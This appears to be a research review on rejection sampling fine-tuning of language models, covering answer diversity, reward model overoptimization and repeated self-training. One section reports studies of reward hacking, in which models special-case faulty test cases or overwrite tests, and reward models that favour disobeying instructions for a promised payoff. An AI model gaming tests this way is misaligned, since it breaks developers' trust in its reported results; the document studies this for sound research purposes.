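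The model trained on the varied set was also tested on 441 harder problems, 406 of which an existing geometry solver had failed to solve. It answered 24.2% correctly in a single attempt and solved 68.9% at least once in 16 attempts. Yue and Qu give no result on this test for a matched model trained on less varied solutions, so these scores don't show whether variety helped the model handle harder problems.

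Their audit also suggests that many accepted answers to the harder problems rest on unsound reasoning. GPT-5.4 checked one solution with the correct final number for each of 195 problems from the harder set. It classified the reasoning as sound in 12 cases, unsound in 181 and uncertain in two. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked, though about 12% of the negative verdicts involved diagram details that the text did not fully specify.

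These were selected solutions to difficult test problems, so the share of unsound solutions in the training data may have been much lower. But a filter that checks only the final number can accept several solutions that differ mainly in their mistakes. A diversity measure would count those solutions as varied, and selecting for variety could favour unusual errors.

### Keeping the number of examples fixed

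Experiments that keep the training set the same size show more clearly what variety contributes. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) compared three sets of 50 examples: 50 problems with one correct solution each, 25 problems with two each, and 10 problems with five each. The models trained on them performed about equally well.

This suggests that several solutions to one problem can sometimes replace solutions to other problems. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of answer diversity, because adding solutions per problem meant removing problems, and the effects of the two changes could have cancelled out. Fifty examples may also be enough to teach a style of reasoning but too few to reveal differences in what the model learns from individual problems. The researchers attribute the results mainly to the quality of the reasoning in the examples.

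*Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) instead keeps the number of training updates equal. It compares 12 passes over 100 problems with three selected solutions each to one pass over 225 problems with all 16 available solutions each. This removes the advantage of extra computation, but only the smaller set's examples are repeated, and repetition had a large effect in the experiments by Ren and colleagues.

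Deng and colleagues kept the number of examples constant while varying the mistakes in them. Their method joins failed attempts at a problem to a correct solution, with short prompts to reconsider in between. They trained Llama-3-8B on two such datasets, each averaging 1.13 wrong attempts per problem. In one, the attempts led to the most common wrong answer, and in the other they led to different wrong answers where possible. The model trained on varied mistakes scored 74.0% on GSM8K and 43.2% on the harder MATH dataset, compared with 72.3% and 40.7% for the other model, and its answers were shorter.

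This is fairly good evidence that variety can help at a fixed number of attempts, though it concerns answers that ordinary RFT throws away. The less common mistakes may have been more instructive for reasons other than variety. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) also fixed the number of candidate solutions to a single problem at 100, and got better results when they came from ten models rather than one. The model learned from critiques of these solutions, including wrong solutions, so the result doesn't apply directly to RFT either.

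### Tests outside the training distribution

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* comes closest to testing whether varied accepted answers help with unfamiliar problems. In its main comparison, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on twelve solutions to each puzzle, written either by twelve models or by one. Both versions then went through the same RL. The version trained on solutions from twelve models had better coverage afterward, in an evaluation that included puzzles from outside the training domains.

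Using twelve models adds knowledge as well as variety, but the paper controls for this. From a single pool, the researchers chose solutions whose reasoning steps connected in different ways. With the same number of solutions and the same RL, this reproduced the advantage in coverage. Selecting solutions this way also helped when they all came from one model.

These results are the best evidence here that differences in method matter in themselves. The effect of RFT alone is still uncertain, because the scores were measured after RL, which may be what turns varied examples into better performance. Coverage in 64 attempts is also a poor guide to the single answer that most users receive. The solutions came from other models, whereas RFT normally uses the model's own.

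Broader claims about diversity usually cover the instructions as well as the answers. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* that diverse data are essential for out-of-distribution generalisation, while quality matters most in-distribution. But they define a dataset as inputs and outputs together, so a dataset can be diverse because its instructions vary, even if each has only one answer. They also find that different diversity measures predict performance in different settings, and that choosing one definitive measure is practically impossible.

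Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies only how much the model's own accepted answers differ, with the instructions and the number of accepted answers fixed, and tests the model on new kinds of instruction straight after SFT. Researchers could run one using the constraint prompts and IFBench test from Pyatkin and colleagues. They could check sampled answers with a program, then train one copy of a model on similar accepted answers and another on the same number of dissimilar ones. The difference in the two copies' scores on unseen constraints would measure the effect that RFT's supporters attribute to variety.

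## What model developers report from their own training runs

Companies that train large models publish technical reports describing some of their work. These reports cover models and datasets far larger than those in most academic experiments, and developers sometimes mention problems that nobody had set out to study. A report is good evidence that a problem occurred and that the developers chose a particular fix, but weak evidence about the problem's cause, because developers may change the reward model, instructions, data mixture and training settings between versions. Developers also choose which results to publish.

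### Choosing the best of many answers for Llama 2

Meta trained the chat model Llama 2 in five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. According to *Llama 2*, rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) was the only reward-based training until V4. After that, Meta added RL with PPO on top of the model RFT had produced.

In each round, the most recent model with 70 billion parameters generated K answers to every prompt. The best reward model available at the time scored them, and the highest-scoring answer became the new training answer. Training for each new version started from the base model rather than the previous version.

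Meta plotted the rewards for up to 100 answers per prompt. The highest reward kept rising with the number of answers while the median stayed the same, and Meta treats the gap between them as the potential gain from training on the best answer. But Meta measured this gap only on training prompts, using scores from a reward model, so it is weak evidence of how the trained model would answer other prompts.

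The best sampling temperature changed during training. For a model already trained with rewards, the best of 10 to 100 answers earned the highest reward at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, well above the 0.7 that Yuan and colleagues used for mathematics. Training had probably concentrated the model's probabilities on fewer answers, so the model needed a higher temperature to produce the same spread. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, a temperature of 1.25 raises the second to about 0.15. Meta concluded that developers with a limited budget need to readjust the temperature as training proceeds.

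The loss of variety also depended on the prompt. Meta sampled 25 answers to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and measured how much the answers overlapped. After reward-based training, a higher temperature still produced more varied answers to requests such as writing a poem. For questions such as the capital of a country, the model increasingly gave the same answer at every temperature. Repeating an answer is harmless if it is right, and an average over all prompts would hide the difference between creative and factual ones.

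### The version that rhymed less well

Up to V3, Meta trained each version only on answers chosen from the previous version's samples, so V3 learned only from V2's answers. The models improved overall, but some abilities declined. By reading the model's output, Meta's developers found that V3 had more trouble than earlier versions writing rhyming lines of poetry. They then added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data. They say this solved the problem and improved performance considerably, but they give no figures.

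Meta describes the decline as forgetting, but V3 did not inherit weights from V1 or V2. Each version started from the base model, so V3 could learn to rhyme well in its answers only from pretraining and V2's examples. If V2 rhymed a little worse than V1, or if the reward model gave little weight to rhyme, good examples would become rarer with each round. Adding V1's answers would bring some of them back.

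This helps reconcile Meta's experience with the experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which fresh samples reduced forgetting. Their Iterative-SFT kept training the same model, which already had its old abilities, and fresh samples seemed to disturb those abilities less. A developer who restarts from the base model needs training data for every ability the base model lacks, and older samples can help with that.

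Meta did not test this explanation. Between rounds it also collected more human comparisons, trained better reward models and gathered more prompts, any of which could have helped with rhyming. The change in sampling made the training data larger as well as more varied.

Overall scores would not have revealed that V3 had become worse at rhyming. Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety after V3, as scored by Meta's own reward models.

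### An instruction from the start of a conversation

Meta also used the model's own answers to fix a problem in early versions, which tended to stop following a request such as "act as Napoleon" after a few exchanges. Meta took existing conversations, added such a request to every user message, and had the latest model write answers. For training, it kept the request only in the first message, so that the model had to learn to keep following it. Meta made the requests by randomly combining hobbies, languages and public figures, and shortened the wording of half of them.

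Meta called this method Ghost Attention and compared the process to rejection sampling, although it did not mention selecting responses by reward. The trained model followed such requests consistently for more than 20 turns, until the conversation reached the maximum length it could process. It also followed some requests absent from the training data, including one to always answer in haiku.

This is one of the few developer reports of success on an unfamiliar instruction after training on a model's own samples. The evidence is a few illustrated examples, and Meta both varied the instructions and sampled the answers. The result is therefore consistent with the evidence that varied instructions help models follow new ones, but it doesn't show that varied answers to the same instruction would also help.

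### Varied programs in MusaCoder

*MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest reason for keeping several answers. The team at Moore Threads, which makes graphics processors (GPUs), trained models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run directly on these chips. Each task gives the model a program written with PyTorch, a widely used software library, and the model has to write a kernel that does the same calculation. The checker compiles each candidate, compares its results with PyTorch's on random inputs, rejects programs that simply call PyTorch's ready-made functions, and measures its speed.

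In early experiments, Cheng and colleagues kept only the best verified program for each task. The model learned the task format, but after SFT its output entropy fell to about a tenth of its earlier value. They considered this harmful to the subsequent RL, because a model that keeps writing the same few kinds of program gives RL little variety to work with.

They therefore kept all the correct programs and grouped them by similarity of code, structure, memory use and other technical features. They then took representatives from each group, 4 to 8 programs per task in total. In each pass over the data, the model trained on one of these programs for each task, drawn at random.

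The collapse in the first version fits the theory of accepted samples, since always choosing the best answer, unlike choosing one at random, favours the kind of program that tends to be best. Cheng and colleagues changed both the selection rule and the number of programs kept, so it is unclear which mattered more. They say supervised training lasted one epoch. If that includes RFT, the model trained on only one program per task, and the improvement came from choosing that program differently.

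Their checker also makes variety less risky than it was in the geometry experiments, where many answers reached the right number by unsound reasoning. A kernel that gives correct results on random inputs may still fail on an unusual one, but it is unlikely to have passed by luck.

Cheng and colleagues compared the larger of their two models, which has 27 billion parameters, with a version that skipped RFT. Both versions had eight attempts at each task in KernelBench, a standard set of such problems, and neither had yet gone through RL:

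| Measure | With RFT | Without RFT |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved at least once in eight attempts | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Attempts that were correct | 79.4% | 75.1% |
| Attempts correct and more than 1.1 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Attempts correct and more than 1.1 times as fast as compiled PyTorch | 4.1% | 3.8% |

RFT raised the share of correct attempts by 4.3 percentage points, but it raised the share of tasks solved at least once by only 2.2 points, or five to six of the 250 tasks. So RFT improved reliability on tasks the model could already solve more than it helped the model solve new ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the version without RFT skipped the whole stage, including the extra training.

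RL later raised the share of tasks solved to 93.2%. The published comparisons include no RL run that started from the narrow, single-program version, which a test of the stated aim would require. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) does test the idea, using the small model Qwen3-4B. After RL, models first fine-tuned on answers that used different strategies solved 15.4% to 18.0% of a held-out set of problems at least once in 64 attempts. The best model first fine-tuned on ordinary samples solved 12.3%, and a model that went straight to RL solved 11.4%. By this measure, ordinary RFT before RL helped little at best, and three of its four versions did worse than going straight to RL. These results support the reasoning behind MusaCoder, though they come from different tasks and count a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds.

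### What later developers use the stage for

Developers of several later models use rejection sampling to combine the abilities of separately trained models. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek used SFT and RL to train expert models for areas such as programming and mathematics, then trained the final model on selected answers from these experts. DeepSeek wanted to keep the accuracy of an internal reasoning model while making the answers clearer and shorter. In *MintAct*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a similar stage for Apple models that operate phones, desktop computers and websites and call software tools. They trained one RL specialist for each of these four areas, then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' successful attempts.

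The accepted answers in these cases come from models that RL has already improved. Hou and colleagues found that such answers were the best training data in their experiments, so the earlier RL may be why a final model handles new requests well.

When these developers mention variety, they usually mean a wider range of tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes a model trained by RL alone, which reasoned well but mixed languages and was limited at writing and at answering open questions. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek ran a first round of RL, applied rejection sampling and SFT to reasoning and general tasks, and then ran RL again. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that the SFT stage used about 800,000 examples. About 200,000 of these were not reasoning problems, and according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek added them to make the dataset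 more diverse. Lambert reports that the larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B follow R1's overall recipe.

Gao and colleagues gave each task area a quarter of the training mixture. Because they had about 37,800 successful attempts on phones but only 7,000 on websites, each website attempt counted more than five times as much as a phone attempt. This keeps website tasks from being underrepresented, but it adds no new ones and makes the model train on the existing ones more often.

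### How many answers they sample and which they keep

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. The answers usually came from the best model of the previous round, but sometimes from the one best at a particular skill. Meta mixed the selected answers with machine-written data aimed at specific abilities.

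More recent developers often sample much less. Gao and colleagues had their specialist models attempt each phone, desktop and website task once, and each tool task four times to get enough successes. Another model judged which attempts succeeded. A single attempt at each phone, desktop and website task cannot produce varied accepted answers to the same instruction, so any benefit of this stage in those three areas must come from something else.

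*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for agents that act in the physical world. Between two stages of RL, its developers sampled four answers per question, favoured questions on which the samples agreed about the final answer, to guard against lucky guesses, and retrained from the original pretrained model. Such a rule favours easy questions. If all four answers had to be right, a question the model gets right nine times in ten would pass 66% of the time, and one it gets right half the time would pass only 6% of the time. The developers drew their questions from a collection balanced by type of task, which keeps many kinds of task in the data but doesn't restore the hard questions within each kind.

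*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) describes models that answer weather questions by writing and running code. The developers kept at most two accepted attempts per question to stop repeated successes from dominating the data. When more than two qualified, they preferred those with fewer errors, then fewer steps, then shorter text. Of the attempts by the 4-billion-parameter model, 31.7% earned full credit and used the required tool, compared with 55.0% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

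These preferences give clean examples, but the two that remain are likely to be similar. They also remove many attempts in which the model made a mistake and then corrected it, although such attempts were eligible. A model trained this way may get less practice at recovering from errors, which seemed to account for much of RL's advantage in Chu and colleagues' card game.

### Comparisons with and without the stage

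Few developers publish a test that isolates rejection sampling. *Llama 2* includes no matched model trained without it. DeepSeek identifies three intermediate checkpoints of R1. Scores from before and after the SFT stage can show that stage's immediate effect, but not how good the final model would have been without it, because the second round of RL might have produced some of the same gains. Gao and colleagues report that every stage of MintAct's training contributed to the result.

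*Zephyrus-R1* has a more useful design, with some models trained by RFT alone, some by RL alone and some by RFT followed by RL. Comparing the last two groups would show what RFT adds before RL.

*OneReason Technical Report* (2026) compares RFT with running RL on all domains together, as ways of combining skills in one recommendation model. For RFT, the developers trained models with RL in separate domains, then fine-tuned one model on their selected answers. They expected RL alone to help less when a model has to find a broad set of suitable items, so they measured the share of relevant items among its top 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64 recommendations. A model that keeps suggesting nearly the same thing can do well on the top-1 measure and badly on the top-64 measure. The comparison covers the four domains used in the recommendation tests, where the instruction stays much the same and only the user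 and the items change.

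## Studies of flawed rewards and repeated rounds

Meta's developers had to read Llama 2's output to notice that one version had become worse at rhyming. Other researchers have deliberately studied such failures by selecting answers with reward models they knew were imperfect, training on answers that passed a strict filter, and repeating self-training for several rounds.

### When more samples make the selected answer worse

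A reward model sometimes overrates an answer, and choosing the highest-scoring answer favours overrated ones. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer. Good answers make up 20% and score 8, mediocre ones make up 79% and score 5, and the remaining 1% are long, confident and wrong, but the reward model gives them 10. Best-of-N selects a wrong answer whenever the N samples include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ. It selects a good answer when the samples include a good one and no wrong one, which happens with probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.79ᴺ.

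| N | Good answer selected | Mediocre answer selected | Wrong answer selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| 4 | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| 16 | 83% | 2% | 15% |
| 64 | 53% | 0% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 0% | 92% |

Always taking the top-scoring answer makes the share of good answers peak at N = 14 and then fall, while the average score keeps rising. A developer who used N = 64 for rejection sampling this way would get a training set in which nearly half the answers were wrong. If the developer instead picked at random from the answers scoring at least 8, only 1 in 21 would be wrong, however many samples the model wrote.

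Some scoring errors are less harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals an answer's true quality plus independent random noise. If quality and noise both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the average score is 2.50 for the best of 16 answers and 3.31 for the best of 64. Half of each average comes from quality and half from noise. Drawing more samples selects for more noise but also for more quality, so the answers never get worse on average. In the paper's experiments, true quality eventually fell, so the reward models must have had more damaging errors as well.

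Human judgments would have been too expensive for these experiments, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A small model then chose the best of N answers, and the large one scored the choice. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original model's answers, the large model's score closely followed

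$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the small reward model's size and training data. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For best-of-N, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so the decline is slow. If the peak came at N = 64, for example, the benefit would disappear completely only at about 890,000 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

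Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used newer models to measure the effect of more data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores. They trained smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select among N answers, up to 8,192, to each of 128 new prompts. The best true score at any N rose roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less than the one before. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the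 exact formula.

Their theory also suggests why unfamiliar instructions are a problem. It limits the gain in true quality to

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence from the original model, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the limit stops rising at about N = 5,400. With p = 0.01%, as might be the case for a prompt unlike those in the comparisons, it stops at about N = 56.

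These figures are only illustrative, because the theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others. Under that assumption, comparing two answers gives no information about similar ones, whereas real reward models apply what they learn from one answer to others like it. The experiments also added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so the improvement may come as much from a wider range of instructions as from more data.

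### Reward models on unfamiliar instructions

The reward model that Kirk and colleagues used lost only about four points of accuracy when it moved from Reddit posts to news articles. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested a much wider range of changes. They created 69 pairs of training and test sets and measured how often a reward model trained on the training set chose the better of two answers in the test set.

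Some of the results were surprisingly good, given that guessing would be right 50% of the time. A reward model based on LLaMA-30B and trained only on Python programming chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. One trained on easy pattern puzzles was right on 75% of much harder ones.

Other tests separated following instructions from the features that usually accompany it. After training on ordinary instructions, the reward models often preferred an answer that disobeyed the instruction if the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction was to give an inaccurate one. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise features that usually accompany good answers, which would also explain their success on history questions. Larger models did better when the subject or difficulty changed,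 but not on these more targeted tests.

The reward model's choices also resembled a simple rule of preferring whichever answer the pretrained model assigns a higher probability. They agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples but were correct on only 66%. A reward model with this preference could make rejection sampling favour a model's most typical answers and reduce variety even among good ones, although Clymer and colleagues did not test this.

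The GENIES benchmark collects 15 of the most difficult changes between training and test instructions. Reward models fine-tuned with a standard method were right 94% of the time when the training and test instructions were of the same kind. When the kinds differed, the same method barely improved on the simple probability rule, scoring 4% on a scale where the rule scores 0% and matching the model's demonstrated ability would score 48%. The best alternative, which used a direction in the model's internal activations, scored 12% but was near or below chance on 6 of the 15 changes.

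Clymer and colleagues chose these 15 partly because standard training failed on them, so the results show how reward models can fail but not how often they do. In rejection sampling, a reward model compares answers from a single model, and few of those answers may contain such deliberate traps.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) shows how a poor reward model affects selection. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each question, a reward model from the OpenAssistant project selected one, and the researchers checked whether it was correct.

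They also tested a remedy that they call caution. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, using Llama's answers to GSM8K training questions. A large prediction error indicates an unusual answer, and the researchers either subtract this error from the reward or ignore the reward and simply choose the answer with the smallest error. The table gives accuracy in percent:

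| Test | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward minus error, N = 512 | Smallest error, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

More samples eventually lowered accuracy on all three tests. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model worked better than using it. For one word problem about laundry, the reward model scored 1,000 answers and ranked first a long solution that mixed up two people's amounts and left out the required final line. With the penalty for unusual answers, the same solution ranked 996th.

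Answer format probably explains part of these results. Many BigBench-Hard questions have only a few possible answers, so 1.7% is well below what guessing should give. Some of the selected answers may have contained the right result in a form the checker couldn't read. If so, the penalty for unusual answers would help by favouring the normal format. Yu and colleagues call the two harder tests out-of-distribution because the small network trained only on GSM8K answers. They did not compare how the reward model itself performs on familiar and unfamiliar instructions of equal difficulty.

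Flaws like these affect best-of-N and RFT differently. Best-of-N uses the reward model on every new request. If the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar requests, an independent measure of quality should peak at a smaller N on the out-of-distribution test than on the in-distribution test. RFT uses the reward model only during training, but scoring errors can still affect responses to new requests because the trained model learns the habits that earned high scores, such as writing too much. Such a habit may lower the scores on both tests, leaving the generalisation gap almost unchanged. A developer who scored both tests with the same reward model might even see an improvement.

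### Habits that a correct answer can carry

A filter that rejects every bad outcome can still accept reasoning that encourages bad behaviour. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues (2025) showed this with short programming tasks in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. Each task included several test cases, one of which had the wrong expected result, so a program could pass them all only by treating the faulty case specially. Doing so is a form of reward hacking, in which a model does what appears to earn a high score instead of what the task requires.

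Azarbal and colleagues first instructed GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it special-cased in 28% of its answers. They then sampled ten answers per task and kept only honest solutions, using another language model as the judge and checking the results by hand. Finally, they removed the instruction about special-casing from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the 146 remaining examples, each with its reasoning.

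The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original model on new tasks from the same source, although every training example ended in an honest program. Azarbal and colleagues had expected training on honest answers to reduce hacking, and it did when they kept the hacking instruction in the training prompts.

The written reasoning is the most likely cause. The reasoning mentioned test cases in 50% of the filtered examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and recognised that one was wrong in 20%. When asked to write a program that finds the smallest of three numbers, the model considered adding a condition to get around the faulty test, but then wrote a correct program. Training on such examples without the hacking instruction seems to have taught the model to think about the tests unprompted, and on other tasks these thoughts led to hacks.

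The same examples also increased hacking in GPT-4o, but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. For every model, removing the instruction before training led to more hacking than leaving it in.

One reader of the post suggested that the judge might have missed some hacks. Azarbal had found and removed two or three such cases, and the effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task that needed no judge. Another reader suspected that the filter had removed tasks that were easy to hack and left those where the model only talked about hacking. Sampling ten answers per task reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out, since most tasks, though perhaps not all, should yield at least one honest answer. Several readers asked for a test of training on the programs without the reasoning. Azarbal agreed that it would be valuable, and until someone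 runs it, the explanation is plausible but unproven.

Ordinary RFT uses the same prompts for sampling and training, the condition that reduced hacking here. The risk is greater for methods that change the prompt between the two steps. Zelikman and colleagues, for example, give the model the correct answer as a hint during sampling, then remove it for training. The resulting reasoning could teach a model to work backwards from an answer it won't have when a user asks a new question.

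RFT also can't train directly against the hacks it detects, because it only discards them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) used RL on Qwen3-4B in two settings with deliberate loopholes: a programming task where the model could overwrite the tests, and a medical conversation that partly rewarded flattery. It tested interventions that included penalties for detected hacks, and the best intervention performed about as well as training without the loophole. This is encouraging for RL, but it doesn't establish how well a penalty works against habits the detector misses.

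Developers could easily miss hacking if they only compared results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Hacking increased on tasks from the training source, so it doesn't depend on a change of distribution. Accuracy could also rise on both kinds of task while hacking became more common, much as mathematics scores improved in the experiments by Ren and colleagues while the models became less safe. Developers have to measure hacking directly, preferably on tasks where it would increase the reward.

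### Sampling from a narrower model each round

Repeated self-training can reduce variety even with a perfect filter. Suppose a model solves a problem by two equally good methods, each half the time, so that two of its answers use different methods with probability 0.5. The developers sample four correct answers and train the model until it uses the methods in the same proportions as the sample. By chance, the sample usually contains more of one method than the other. The expected probability that two answers use different methods falls by a quarter each round, to 0.375, 0.28 and then 0.21. With 100 sampled answers, it would fall by 1% per round.

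Real training is less extreme, because a model doesn't match the sample for each problem exactly and also learns from related problems. But nothing in the loop pushes the model back towards balance, and a method that disappears from both the samples and the model can return only from outside the loop. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) shows more generally that repeatedly replacing the training data with a finite sample from the model reduces expected diversity. Keeping earlier data can prevent this.

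Model collapse is the damage caused by repeatedly training a model on its own output. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), common and easily learned patterns become over-represented, rare and complex ones fade, and the effects can appear after only a few rounds. If training continues indefinitely without real data, the model eventually produces only a single outcome.

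Much of this theory concerns unfiltered output, so it applies only partly to RFT. A verifier adds outside information in every round and can stop errors from accumulating. But it can't restore correct answers that the model no longer writes, and it tends to worsen the imbalance between easy and hard instructions.

A limit of one accepted answer per instruction removes most of this imbalance. But if the model answers every instruction ten times, 35% of the instructions with a pass rate of 10% would still have no accepted answer. If training mostly on easy instructions then lowered that pass rate to 5%, 60% of them would have none in the next round. Filling these gaps requires more samples, hints, or answers from a person or a stronger model.

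### Three rounds of self-training

In *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put two small Qwen2.5 models and Llama-2-7B through three rounds of RFT, training each on its own correct solutions to GSM8K or the harder MATH problems. They treated two other sets of mathematics questions, MAWPS and SAT-Math, as out-of-domain tests.

With plain repeated RFT, accuracy on the familiar problems began to fall after the first or second round, and accuracy on the out-of-domain tests fell in most cases. Yuan and colleagues tried mixing in some of the data from earlier rounds, and keeping all of it, but neither prevented the decline.

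Yuan and colleagues' own remedy combines the trained model's weights with the original model's after each round. They randomly drop some of the weight changes, enlarge the rest to compensate, and average the result equally with the original weights. This kept accuracy from collapsing on the familiar problems and generally restored out-of-domain accuracy to about the original level, sometimes higher. Given several attempts at each familiar problem, the merged models also solved more problems at least once than the original models or the unmerged trained models did. That could reflect more varied solutions or just better accuracy, because Yuan and colleagues did not measure variety directly.

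Pooling failed for Yuan and colleagues even though adding answers from earlier rounds reportedly solved Llama 2's problem with rhyme. Meta restarted each version from the base model, whereas Yuan and colleagues continued training the same one, and pooled answers don't undo changes already made to the weights. Merging undoes some of those changes. A lower learning rate might have had a similar effect, as it did in the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, but Yuan and colleagues used a single rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, with three passes over the data in each round.

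They offer a different explanation, that self-training mainly changes the middle layers of the network, which by their measure matter least for mathematics. But the middle layers also changed most when they trained the network on a limited amount of real data, so this pattern isn't specific to training on a model's own answers.

The out-of-domain tests were fairly close to the training problems, and neither used a new kind of instruction. Yuan and colleagues suggest that MAWPS closely resembles them, and training raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy on that test from 12.8% to 62.9%. The reported SAT-Math scores are all multiples of 1/32, so that test probably had only 32 questions, each worth about 3 percentage points.

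Merging can also sharply reduce accuracy. In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a larger model's answers. Its MAWPS accuracy fell from 90.0% to 72.8% after training, and to 24.5% after merging. Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 64.1% to 55.1% after training but rose to 76.6% after merging, so the effect of merging seems hard to predict.

Other remedies have less evidence. *DIVE* (2025) tries to preserve variety by sampling more answers per question and pooling the data from all earlier rounds. Yuan and colleagues left the best mixture of real and model-written data to future work and did not test a limit on accepted answers per question. Testing these measures one at a time, with the total number of examples fixed, could show whether each one helps.

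Such an experiment would need results from every round. The clearest warning sign is a widening generalisation gap, with accuracy rising on familiar instructions and falling on unfamiliar ones. Once accuracy on familiar instructions starts falling too, the gap may stop growing or even shrink while the model gets worse at both. Separate scores for easy and hard instructions would help at that stage, because a model's average can stay steady if it answers easy instructions more reliably but stops solving hard ones.
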